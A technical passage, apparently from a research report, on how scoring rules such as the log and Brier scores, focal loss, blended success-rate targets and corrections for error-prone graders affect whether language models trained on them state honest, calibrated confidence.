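Selten also objected that the log score's infinite penalty makes giving zero probability to something extremely improbable "an unforgivable sin", a value judgement he called unacceptable (quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues). But neutrality is a value judgement too. Putting a 10% risk of an accident at 1% may do far more harm than putting a 1% risk at 10%, and it seems reasonable to want a score that reflects this.

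The main argument of principle for the log score is locality, the idea that a forecast should be judged only by the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose the first of three options is correct, and one forecast gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 while another gives 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The original Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps for all options, is 0.32 for the first forecast and 0.26 for the second. Lower is better, so the second forecast wins even though it gave the correct option less probability. Under the log score, the first forecast does better, at 0.51 against 0.54 (own arithmetic).

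José Bernardo proved in 1979 that the log score is the only smooth, proper rule whose loss depends only on the probability given to the option that happened. Let s(x) be the loss when that probability is x. If the honest forecast minimizes the expected loss, moving a little probability from one option to another must not change that loss to first order, so x·s′(x) has the same value for every option. With three or more options, that can hold for every honest forecast only if x·s′(x) is constant, which makes s a logarithm.

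The locality argument for the log score doesn't apply to forecasts with two outcomes, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other, which makes every rule local. Confidence that an answer is right is a forecast of this kind. Locality therefore matters only when training scores a whole distribution over three or more options.

Philosophers have mostly favoured the Brier score. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew argued in 2010 that a quadratic measure of inaccuracy avoids conflicts between assessing credences one at a time and assessing them together. Pettigrew later relied on a symmetry requirement that closely resembles Selten's neutrality.

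Levinstein objected that their approach leads to bad updating. Suppose someone gives credence 0.49 to there being a squirrel in her attic, 0.01 to a ghost, and 0.50 to nothing being there. She then hears a faint noise, which lowers her credence in nothing being there to 0.10. If she picks new credences that minimise her expected Brier score under the old ones, she adds 0.20 to each of the other two, and her credence in a ghost rises from 0.01 to 0.21. If she minimises the expected log score instead, the ratio between squirrel and ghost stays the same, and her credence in a ghost rises only to 0.018 (own arithmetic).

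Levinstein concludes that the Brier score should not be used to measure inaccuracy at all. The example is a strong objection to using it for this kind of update. But the example needs at least three possibilities, so, like locality, it does not apply to a single confidence number. For such a number, the readers' thresholds and the rule's behaviour in training seem to be better reasons for choosing a rule.

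### What a sum of rules preserves

Trainers can combine several rules. A sum of proper rules with positive weights is also proper, because each rule's expected loss is lowest at c = p, so the weighted sum is lowest there too. If at least one of the rules is strictly proper, the sum is strictly proper, because any other report raises that rule's expected loss and lowers none of the others.

A blend can repair the weak correction of confident errors. With a share α of log score and 1 − α of Brier score, the slope is

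(c − z)(α + 2(1 − α)c(1 − c))

For a wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence, giving the log score a 10% share of the loss raises the slope from 0.02 to 0.12 (own arithmetic). However, any log share, no matter how small, makes the loss unbounded again.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, describe a decision model with about two billion parameters, trained on a weighted average of cross-entropy and the Brier score. The model chooses among options that the user lists and returns a probability for each. They include the Brier score because programs apply thresholds to the probability itself, and because its penalty for rare, confident errors is limited. The blend loses this second advantage because cross-entropy's penalty is unbounded. On 68 recorded questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.042, compared with 0.133 for Jev, a commercial service. The two systems differ in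 much more than their losses, so the comparison is weak evidence for the blend.

Adding an improper term to a proper scoring rule can mean that the honest probability is no longer the best report. For example, if the honest probability is 0.7, adding half of the absolute error to the Brier score moves the best report from 0.7 to 0.8 (own arithmetic).

### Weights on questions and weights on outcomes

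Trainers often weight some examples more heavily than others. The scoring rule stays proper if the weights depend only on the question. For example, multiplying the loss on a medical question by 5 multiplies the expected loss of every possible report by 5, so the best report doesn't change.

Weights that depend on the outcome move the optimum. If right answers count four times as much as wrong ones, the expected Brier score becomes 4p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest at

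c = 4p/(1 + 3p)

For p = 0.2 this is 0.5. Every strictly proper rule gives the same result, because the weights effectively multiply the odds of a right answer by 4.

This can easily happen by accident. Suppose a model gets 90% of its questions right, and a trainer balances the data by counting each wrong answer nine times. An answer that is right with probability 0.9 then has an optimal confidence of 0.5. Anyone who knows the weights can undo the distortion by dividing the odds of the trained confidence by the factor by which the weights multiplied them. In the 4 to 1 example, a confidence of 0.5 has odds of 1, and dividing by 4 gives odds of 0.25, which is the original probability of 0.2.

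Question weights can also move the best confidence away from the honest probability if the model can't tell the questions apart. Suppose it has to give the same confidence to two groups of equal size, one with an accuracy of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The best confidence is 0.7 with equal weights, but 0.8 if the first group counts three times as much (own arithmetic). The weights then carry information about the outcome that the model lacks. A trainer should therefore check whether the model can recognise hard questions before weighting them more heavily.

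### Why focal loss is not proper

Focal loss is a popular modification of the log score in which the weight depends on both the outcome and the report. Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where huge numbers of easy examples would otherwise swamp the hard ones. If q is the probability given to what happened, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ ln q

γ is often 2, and setting it to 0 gives the log score. The extra factor reduces the loss on outcomes the model already predicts well.

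Focal loss rewards underconfidence. At an honest confidence of 0.9, focal loss with γ = 2 multiplies the log loss by 0.01 if the answer is right and by 0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer gets 81 times the weight of a right one, so the model can reduce its expected loss by lowering its confidence. Expected loss is lowest when the model reports about 0.58 for an honest probability of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.9 and 0.85 for 0.99 (own arithmetic).

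Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues nevertheless found in 2020 that image and text classifiers trained with focal loss were often better calibrated than ones trained with cross-entropy. This can happen because large networks trained with cross-entropy tend to become overconfident, and focal loss, whose optimum is underconfident, pushes the other way. How well the two errors cancel depends on the model and the length of training, so focal loss is a risky way to get honest probabilities.

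A cleaner remedy is to correct the model's confidence after training with focal loss. Nontawat Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved in 2021 that focal loss is not strictly proper, and gave a formula that recovers the true probability from its optimum. In the example with γ = 2, the formula turns 0.69 back into 0.9. Viacheslav Komisarenko and Meelis Kull showed in 2024 that focal loss is equivalent to raising the confidence by a fixed formula and then applying a proper loss to the result, which suggests reporting the raised number. The correction is exact only at the optimum, so a model that has stopped short of it may still be miscalibrated.

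### Brier, log and linear scores in the same training run

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether using a proper scoring rule makes a difference in training. In their method, post-rationale distribution optimisation, a model writes a short rationale. A program then reads the probability that the model gives each answer option as its next word. The most likely option is the model's answer, and its probability is the confidence. Training improves the Brier score of these probabilities against the answer key. Training does not reward the rationale, and a penalty keeps it close to what the original model would write.

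As a control, the team replaced the Brier score with the linear score 2q − 1, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This is the average reward of a model that samples its answer from these probabilities and gets 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Both scores are computed from the same probabilities, so the gradient reaches the model by the same path. But the linear score rewards claims of certainty, like the payment scheme in Neyman's weather example.

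The experiments used MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and GSM8K-Verify, in which the model judges whether a proposed answer to a school maths problem is correct. Each run had 400 training steps, with eight questions per step and four pieces of reasoning per question, and the team repeated each run with three random seeds. Before testing, they corrected every model's overall confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant.

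The main measure was the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. To calculate it, you rank answers from most to least confident and average the error rates among the top one, the top two and so on. AURC is lower when errors are rarer or have lower confidence. The table gives differences between training on the Brier score and training on another rule, and negative numbers favour Brier training.

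| Model and task | AURC, against linear | AURC, against log | Brier score, against log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | −0.104 | −0.009 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | −0.119 | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K-Verify | −0.135 | +0.011 | +0.016 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K-Verify | +0.003 | +0.037 | +0.024 |

Brier training beat linear training clearly in three of the four cases, while accuracy did not differ reliably in any of them. This is good evidence that the shape of the score matters. The result is a little surprising because each question has one fixed correct answer, so a model with unlimited capacity would put all its probability on that answer under either score. But the small models in the study can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, and when they can't, the linear score rewards certainty while the Brier score rewards the honest probability. Gao and colleagues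 note that the experiment supports this account of the incentives but doesn't prove what happens inside the network.

The team also compared Brier training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that here rewarded correct answers. After GRPO and before temperature scaling, the two Qwen3 models assigned a confidence of at least 0.99 to between 61% and 69% of their wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 1% or less after Brier training. Across four models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, Brier training lowered AURC by 0.106 to 0.161 and raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points. With a confidence threshold chosen in hindsight to keep the error rate at 20% or below, the models could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions.

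The results on GSM8K-Verify were less favourable. The smaller Qwen3 model ranked its answers better after Brier training than after GRPO, but its accuracy was 2.7 points lower, and still 2.0 points lower when the team added two more seeds. The larger model showed no reliable difference on either measure. Evidently, training the final probabilities with a proper score does not replace training that improves the reasoning.

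Another control compared scoring the average of several reports with scoring each report separately. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 0.7, and a model states 0.4 after one piece of reasoning and 1.0 after another, although neither contains any evidence about the outcome. The average report is 0.7 and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, but the separate reports have an average expected score of 0.30 (own arithmetic). The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the reports. Training on the score of the average therefore does not penalize this variance, which hurts a user who sees only one report. Scoring each report separately gave better Brier scores for single reports in three of the four cases and for averaged reports in all four.

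Log training beat Brier training in one case, the larger Qwen3 model on GSM8K-Verify. The log-trained model had a lower AURC and even a lower Brier score, although the other model was trained on the Brier score. This held for all three seeds. The smaller model showed the same tendency on this task, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and on MMLU-Pro the two rules were about equal.

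The different slopes of the two losses may explain this result. In the case where Brier training lost, it left 92% of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.99 before temperature scaling, where the Brier slope is almost zero. The log-trained model was less extreme. But the rule can't be the only cause, because Brier training without the penalty that held the reasoning in place reduced that figure to 31%. Adding a small log-score term might help such a model, since it restores the slope without moving the optimum. Gao and colleagues compared the pure rules but not a blend, so it is unknown whether a blend would have closed the gap.

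## Building a target from single outcomes and success rates

The scoring rules so far compare the stated confidence with a single outcome, 0 or 1. A trainer who has sampled several answers to the same question can use their outcomes to set a target t anywhere between 0 and 1. For a question that the model gets right in 6 of 10 attempts, the obvious candidates for t are the following.

| Target for the confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
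|---|---|---|
| Outcome of that answer, z | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate on the question, s | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blend of the two, with λ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The outcome z is unbiased because it averages to the true chance of being right over many attempts, but each single outcome is far from that chance. The success rate s is much steadier, but it is the same for a careful derivation and a lucky guess on the same problem. The blend t = λs + (1 − λ)z is a compromise between the two. Whether it keeps the honest probability optimal depends on what information the model has when it states its confidence.

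### Early success-rate targets

The first people to train written confidence used supervised fine-tuning, so they had to construct a target. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. They sorted the problems into sub-tasks by digit count and number format, took 100 problems from each, and had the model answer each once. The target for every answer in a sub-task was the percentage of answers the model got right in that sub-task.

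This success rate is measured over similar questions rather than repeated attempts at one question, and Lin and colleagues admit that it produces some bad targets. For example, a correct "10 × 10 = 100" could receive a low confidence target because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

They also trained a version on single outcomes. After each answer, this version gave a probability for the word "True", and training lowered the cross-entropy between that probability and whether the answer was correct. On new questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the version trained on success rates had the better Brier score (0.220, against 0.337 for the single-outcome version). On multiplication and division, the single-outcome version did better (0.117 against 0.155), and a constant probability did as well as the success-rate version. The two versions also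 differed in how they expressed confidence and in how easily the team could stop training before overfitting, so the experiment doesn't settle which target is better.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". Under cross-entropy, this is exactly equivalent to training on a target of 2/3, though they call it an approximation. The 20 copies with loss −ln c and the 10 with loss −ln(1 − c) add up to 30 times the loss for that target. The model produced its probability at the last word of the question, before giving any answer, so a question-level target was appropriate. On held-out trivia questions, the largest model had a Brier score of 0.151 and an AUROC of 0.864.

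A success rate doesn't quite measure knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Owain Evans, in which a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 picks at random and is right about three times in four. But that 0.75 is exactly what a user needs when deciding whether to trust the next answer.

The success rate also depends on the prompt and the model. The trained model predicted an 18% chance that it would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, but a 78% chance when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. In a comparison of two models with different training data, each predicted a chance of success about five to seven percentage points higher, on average, for questions that only it could answer than for questions that only the other could. Targets collected from one model may therefore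 be wrong for another, or for the same model after more training.

Later work includes *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains written confidence on single outcomes with a version of the Brier score. Other teams derived targets from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, from agreement between sampled answers, or from another language model's grades. Ma, Wen and colleagues arrived at the blend of s and z in March 2026, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, and Wang and colleagues did so in September.

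### Why the blend keeps the question-level optimum

Wang and colleagues prove that the blend does not move the optimum for a question. Suppose a model makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of being right, and z is the outcome of one of them. The mean of z is p. The success rate s is an average of n outcomes that all have mean p, so its mean is p too. The mean of the blend is therefore

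λp + (1 − λ)p = p

The outcome z is one of the n outcomes in s, so z and s are not independent. That doesn't matter here, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the parts are independent.

The loss also has to accept fractions. A scoring rule defines only the loss for a right answer, which we can write as ℓ(c, 1), and the loss for a wrong one, ℓ(c, 0). Wang and colleagues connect the two with a straight line:

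ℓ(c, t) = t ℓ(c, 1) + (1 − t) ℓ(c, 0)

A target of 0.8 then counts as 80% of a right answer and 20% of a wrong one, just as in the method of copying questions. Since t appears only in straight-line form, averaging over attempts simply replaces it with its mean:

expected loss = p ℓ(c, 1) + (1 − p) ℓ(c, 0)

This is the expected loss for single outcomes. Under a strictly proper rule, it is lowest only at c = p, so p stays the unique optimum for every λ from 0 to 1.

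The proof uses only the fact that the blend's mean is p, so it also holds for any other target with that mean, such as the success rate from a separate batch of attempts.

Cross-entropy with a fractional target, −t ln c − (1 − t) ln(1 − c), already has the straight-line form. Squared error doesn't seem to, because expanding (c − t)² produces a t². But it can be rearranged as

(c − t)² = t(1 − c)² + (1 − t)c² − t(1 − t)

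The first two terms are the linear version of the Brier score. The last term does not contain c, so it changes neither the optimum nor the gradient. A trainer can therefore use a fraction directly as the target in the squared error, and the proof still holds.

The same is true of every loss built from a convex curve φ. With a fractional target, the loss is

φ(t) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(t − c)

and the only part that is not linear in t is φ(t), which again does not contain c. Arindam Banerjee, Xin Guo and Hui Wang proved the general theorem in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005). For every Bregman loss, the best prediction of a quantity from given information is its mean given that information. They also proved a converse, which holds under mild conditions. If the mean is the best constant prediction for every random quantity, the loss must be a Bregman loss.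 So a trainer who uses some other kind of loss can't count on the right mean to produce the right confidence.

Ma and colleagues use the same blend but score it by absolute error, |c − t|, which is not a Bregman loss and is minimized by reporting the median of t. Suppose p = 0.6, λ = 0.5, and the number of attempts is large. Right answers have targets close to 0.8 and wrong answers close to 0.3. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does best by reporting roughly 0.8, because most of the answers are right. If p = 0.4, the targets are about 0.7 and 0.2, and the best report is about 0.2 (own arithmetic). In both cases the best report is more extreme than the honest probability.

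Absolute error does much less harm when the target is the success rate alone, because s is usually close to p and so is its median. Ma and colleagues add the success rate because single outcomes are noisy and because they push a model towards overly sharp probabilities. The second problem comes from losses such as absolute error. Under a strictly proper rule, training on single outcomes keeps the honest probability optimal, and noise is their only drawback.

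Rounding the success rate to a yes or no also changes the mean. If a trainer labels a question 1 whenever more than half of the attempts succeed, a question with p = 0.6 gets the label 1 almost every time when n is large, so the optimal confidence is close to 1. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) makes this point for data on which human annotators disagree. The honest distribution is optimal when the training target is the share of annotators who chose each label, but not when it is the majority vote. The label of one randomly chosen annotator would be noisy but unbiased.

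The proposition applies to a loss that treats the confidence as a number. Ordinary fine-tuning on text, which Wang and colleagues use for this stage, treats "0.80" and "0.30" as different strings to imitate. On the question with 6 right answers out of 10, a model that can't tell the answers apart would learn to write 0.80 about 60% of the time and 0.30 about 40% of the time. These average 0.6, but a user who sees one answer sees either 0.80 or 0.30. The proof therefore shows that the targets have the right average, but not that the trained model will write that average.

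### How much noise the blend removes

A single outcome has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for p = 0.6. The success rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. To find the variance of the blend, it helps to rewrite it as

t = s + (1 − λ)(z − s)

The covariance between z and s is p(1 − p)/n, because z makes up one nth of s and is independent of the rest. The variance of s has the same value, so s and z − s are uncorrelated and their variances simply add. The variance of z − s is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n), which gives

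variance of t = p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − λ)²(1 − 1/n)]

Wang and colleagues use n = 50 and λ = 0.5. The bracket is then 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.265, so the blend has about a quarter of the variance of a single outcome. The table gives the bracket for other choices of n and λ, calculated for this report.

| Weight λ on the success rate | n = 10 | n = 50 | Very large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
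| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

At λ = 0.5, extra attempts soon do little to reduce variance. Going from 10 attempts per question to 50 reduces the bracket only from 0.33 to 0.27, because the answer's own outcome contributes about 0.25 however many attempts there are. Five times as much sampling would be hard to justify for lower variance alone, but 50 attempts also make the targets finer, with steps of 0.01.

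The lower variance makes no difference when the trainer uses all ten answers to the question in the same training step and the model gives them all the same confidence c. Under squared error, each answer contributes a gradient with respect to c that is proportional to c − t, where t is the answer's target. The targets average 0.6 whether they are single outcomes (six ones and four zeros), success rates (ten values of 0.6) or an equal mix of the two (six values of 0.8 and four of 0.3), so the total gradient is the same (own arithmetic).

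The lower variance matters when training uses only some of a question's answers at a time. Wang and colleagues, for example, sampled 50 answers per question but fine-tuned on 34,900 answers to 11,539 questions, or about three per question. The success rate in each target therefore adds information from dozens of answers that the model is not trained on.

For many questions the choice of target doesn't matter either. Before the team balanced its training set, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model had solved the question in all its attempts or in none. On these questions s equals z for every answer, so the blend is the same for every λ.

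Yang and colleagues prove that the earlier decomposition of the Brier score also holds for questions. On average, the Brier score against single outcomes exceeds the squared error against the model's true success rate p by the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p). The team stresses that the two losses measure different things. This is true when they are used for grading, because a confidence equal to p gets an average of p(1 − p) on the first and 0 on the second. But as training losses they have the same optimum, since p(1 − p) does not depend on the confidence c.

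This equivalence holds only if c is the same for every answer to the question. If the confidence varies with the answer, as it should when some answers look better than others, c and z are correlated and the theorem does not apply.

### When the model has read the answer

In Wang and colleagues' format, the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then its confidence. It can therefore use everything in the answer when it states its confidence, so the honest number is the response-level probability, which we call r to distinguish it from the question-level p.

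To find the optimum in this case, separate the answer's own outcome from the others. Let s′ be the success rate among the other n − 1 attempts. The blend can then be written as

t = αz + (1 − α)s′, with α = 1 − λ + λ/n

The weight α is slightly more than 1 − λ because z also counts once inside s. Given the text of the answer, the mean of z is r. The other attempts were sampled independently, so this text carries no further information about them once we know the question, and the mean of s′ is still p. The mean of the target is therefore

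αr + (1 − α)p

This mean is the optimal confidence, by the theorem on Bregman losses. With n = 50 and λ = 0.5, α is 0.51. In the earlier example, the honest probability r is 0.9 for a careful attempt and 0.3 for a shaky one, and the question's average p is 0.6. The optimal confidence is then 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6, or about 0.75, for the careful attempt and about 0.45 for the shaky one. Both are roughly halfway between r and p.

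| What the model writes | Careful answer | Shaky answer | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-level probability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| Optimum under the blend | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.172 |
| Response-level probability | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.150 |

The blend keeps about three quarters of the improvement that comes from reading the answer (own arithmetic). But its confidences are not calibrated, because answers given 0.75 are right 90% of the time and answers given 0.45 are right 30% of the time. Someone who uses only answers with confidence above 0.8 would discard all the careful ones.

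Wang and colleagues derive this bias as (1 − α)(p − r) and present it as a trade-off for a less noisy target. How worthwhile the trade-off is depends on what the model has to learn. To learn which answers look trustworthy, it must detect the difference between the average targets for careful and shaky answers. This difference is 0.6 with single outcomes and 0.6α, about 0.31, with the blend. The noise from the answer's own outcome shrinks by the same factor α, so the difference is no easier to detect. The blend does make p, the difficulty of the question, easier to learn.

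That could still justify the bias in a preliminary stage of training. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of weights, λ = 0.5 gave better results on maths benchmarks than single outcomes or success rates alone, and reinforcement learning against single outcomes can later move the optimum back to r. But the proposition by itself does not show that the blend trains honest response-level confidence. For any λ above 0, the blend does so only where r equals p.

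The team also justifies λ = 0.5 as the largest weight that keeps the target of every right answer above that of every wrong one. At λ = 0.75, for example, a right answer to a question with a success rate of 0.1 has a target of 0.325, below the 0.675 for a wrong answer to a question with a success rate of 0.9. Keeping the targets in this order seems sensible, but it does not guarantee that the trained confidences will be in the same order.

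Suppose one answer is a convincing solution to a hard question, with r = 0.7 and p = 0.2, and another is a hurried solution to an easy question, with r = 0.6 and p = 0.9. Even with λ = 0.5, the optimal confidence under the blend is 0.46 for the convincing solution and 0.75 for the hurried one (own arithmetic), so the answer more likely to be right gets much lower confidence.

Wang and colleagues also score the targets themselves as predictions. On training data with one right and one wrong answer per question, blended targets have a Brier score of 0.079 and an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.317 and 0.5 for success rates. These figures follow from how the targets are constructed. The gap between target and outcome is t − z = λ(s − z), so halving λ divides the Brier score by four. Single outcomes would get a perfect 0 because they would be compared with themselves, so these scores can't be used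 to judge which target trains the better model.

A model can avoid the conflict between p and r by writing one number before the reasoning and another after the answer, as in the format of Finlay and colleagues. Each number then has a target whose mean is the probability the number should express.

### The information behind the target

In general, an accurate target that uses more information than the model has does no harm, but one that uses less pulls the model's confidence towards an average.

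Suppose a human checker goes through each proof line by line, giving half of them a 0.95 chance of being right and the other half 0.45, and her numbers are accurate. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, its best confidence under a Bregman loss is the average of her numbers, 0.7. This is the honest probability given the information it has, since 70% of these proofs are in fact right (own arithmetic). A single outcome is the extreme case, equivalent to the judgement of a checker who has the answer key and always says 0 or 1.

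A target causes problems when it omits information available to the model. Suppose the checker looks only at the question and gives every proof 0.7, while the model can distinguish good proofs from doubtful ones. The model scores best under this target by reporting 0.7 for every proof, regardless of quality. More data would not help, because every new example would have the same target.

Lin and colleagues' targets have this defect. If GPT-3 got 20% of two-digit multiplications right, "10 × 10 = 100" would have a target of 0.2, even though the model can distinguish this unusually easy case from the others. Kadavath and colleagues' question-level targets don't have the defect, because their model has only the question as input when it gives its probability. The blend has it in part, because s uses less information than the model has, while z uses more.

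A training target can use information the model lacks without changing the optimal confidence, provided the target is an accurate probability. This follows from the law of iterated expectations, because averaging a better-informed probability over cases that look alike gives the less-informed one. However, extra information does not ensure accuracy. When Wang and colleagues recreated a method in which another language model marks each answer from 0 to 10, the instructions reserved 8 and 9 for correct answers with minor gaps. Dividing by ten turns such a mark into a confidence of 0.8 or 0.9, although the judge has classed the answer as correct. The mark measures the quality of the reasoning and is not a probability. Agreement between sampled answers can also be a poor estimate of accuracy, because a model that repeats one mistake in every attempt agrees with itself perfectly.

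### A checklist for targets

For a given target and training method, it is usually possible to check whether the honest probability is still the optimum without running an experiment. Consider all the cases that look the same to the model when it writes its confidence, and let q be the share of them in which the answer is right. Honest confidence is c = q. It is the unique optimum if the average loss over these cases has the form

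(positive weight) × [q ℓ(c, 1) + (1 − q) ℓ(c, 0)] + (a term without c)

for a strictly proper ℓ. The following conditions together guarantee this form. They are sufficient but not necessary, because two errors can cancel out, though a trainer who relies on that has to show that they do.

- **The target has the right mean.** Among cases that look alike to the model, t must average q. Single outcomes meet this condition whatever the model can see. Success rates and blends meet it for a confidence written before the answer, but generally not for one written after it.
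- **The weights do not depend on the outcome.** Weights on questions are harmless if the model can recognise the questions they apply to.
- **The loss is linear in t, apart from a term without c.** Cross-entropy, squared error and every other strictly proper loss built from a convex curve meet this condition when they treat the confidence as a number. Absolute error does not.
- **The choice of training examples does not depend on the outcome.** Leaving out a topic is fine. Keeping one right and one wrong answer per question makes every question look like an even bet, and drawing equally many examples for each target value, as Wang and colleagues do, also breaks this condition, because a blended target depends on the outcome.

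## Noisy and biased targets and how to correct them

Under a strictly proper loss, a model learns the average of its targets over answers that look alike to it. A systematic error in the targets therefore carries over into the model's confidence, and more training data doesn't remove it. Averaging the faulty targets gives the shifted optimum. A trainer who knows how the error arose can often undo it.

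### When the grader makes mistakes

In training, the outcome z usually comes from a grader, such as a program that compares answers with a key or a language model that acts as a judge. Suppose the grader passes a share a of the wrong answers and fails a share b of the right ones. An answer that is right with probability p then passes with probability

(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

This is the optimal confidence when the targets are the grader's labels. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, an honest 0.2 becomes 0.27 and an honest 0.9 becomes 0.87. Confidences below two thirds rise and those above it fall (own arithmetic). Checking the trained model with the same grader would not reveal the problem, because the grader passes 27% of answers given a confidence of 0.27.

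Bad graders can do much more damage. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked the work of customer transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If a grader passed 80% of wrong answers and all right ones, the optimal confidence for an answer with a 20% chance of being right would be 0.84 (own arithmetic).

Most research on noisy labels is about classification, where the problem is milder. If a and b are equal, an honest 0.5 stays at 0.5, so the noise doesn't change which answers are more likely right than wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows that unequal rates only move the threshold, for example from 0.5 to 0.525 when a = 0.1 and b = 0.05. The paper's methods achieved over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. But a classifier can make all the right decisions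 with badly distorted probabilities, so such results are weak evidence about confidence.

### Correcting the label

Let y be the grader's label, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Right answers have an average label of 1 − b and wrong ones an average label of a. We want averages of 1 and 0 instead, which we get by subtracting a and dividing by the distance between the two averages:

corrected label = (y − a)/(1 − a − b)

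In the example, a pass becomes 1.059 and a fail becomes −0.118. These values have to lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Some right answers fail and get a low label, so those that pass must get a label above 1 for right answers to average 1. Clipping the labels to that range undoes the correction, because it turns 1.059 back into 1 and −0.118 back into 0.

Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss instead of the label. For an answer that passes, their loss is

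[(1 − a) ℓ(c, 1) − b ℓ(c, 0)]/(1 − a − b)

This is the same as using the corrected label as a fractional target in the linear form of the loss. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) derives an equivalent modified label for outcomes coded as −1 and 1. Averaged over the grader's errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true outcome, so p is again the optimum.

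Squared error handles targets outside the range 0 to 1 well, since the best confidence for a target of 1.059 is simply 1. The log score is riskier because its loss for the same target falls without limit as the confidence c approaches 1. A model that memorises individual answers can therefore keep lowering its loss by moving its confidence closer to 1. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes that a corrected loss can be negative. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected squared and logistic losses stay convex, which rules out local minima that are not global but does not stop the loss from falling without limit.

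With the log score, it is safer to apply the distortion to the model's confidence before comparing it with the label. The loss is then ℓ(a + (1 − a − b)c, y), which is lowest on average when c = p. In the example, the log loss stays between 0 and 3.0, so a single mislabelled answer can't dominate a batch. For squared error, the two methods give the same loss up to a constant factor (own arithmetic). A third option is to train on the raw labels and then undo the distortion in the trained model's confidence, which turns 0.27 back into 0.2.

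Success rates need the same correction. If a grader passes 27 of 100 attempts at a question, the corrected success rate is 0.2. Because the formula is linear, a trainer can also blend s and z computed from raw labels, then correct the result in one step.

The correction makes the targets noisier, as the table shows for answers with p = 0.2 (own arithmetic).

| Grader's error rates | Optimum with raw labels | Corrected pass | Corrected fail | Variance compared with a perfect grader |
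|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0.05 | 0.27 | 1.06 | −0.12 | 1.7 times |
| a = 0.3, b = 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.40 | −0.60 | 6 times |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.4 | 0.44 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 39 times |

With the worst of these graders, a trainer needs about 39 times as many answers to reach the same precision. At a + b = 1, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its labels contain no information about correctness and the formula divides by zero.

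*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* suggests correcting as if the error rates were smaller than they are, as a compromise. Using half of each error rate in the first row gives an optimum of 0.24, between the honest 0.2 and the uncorrected 0.27, with less variance than the full correction (own arithmetic).

### Finding the error rates

The usual way to estimate a and b is to have people label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the grader's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to correct a model's accuracy as measured by a judge. It applies the formula above to an average, a method that goes back to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same formula and works out how the estimate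 behaves in large samples.

Errors in the estimated rates are worse than noise in individual labels, because they shift every target in the same direction. If the human-labelled sample contains 100 wrong answers, an estimate of a = 0.1 has a standard error of 0.03. An error of that size moves the corrected optimum for p = 0.2 by about 0.03, and training on more answers does not reduce the shift. Overestimating a as 0.2 would move the optimum to 0.09. Correcting for only one of the two rates can also be worse than correcting for neither. When a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, correcting only for b moves the optimum from 0.27 to 0.28, further from the honest 0.2 (own arithmetic).

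Published error rates may not measure b, the share of right answers that the grader fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that over 38% of the answers failed by a rule-based maths grader were correct. This is a share of the failed answers, so b also depends on how many of all the answers are right. If the grader never passes a wrong answer, 38% means b = 0.15 when 80% of all answers are right, but b = 0.41 when 60% are (own arithmetic).

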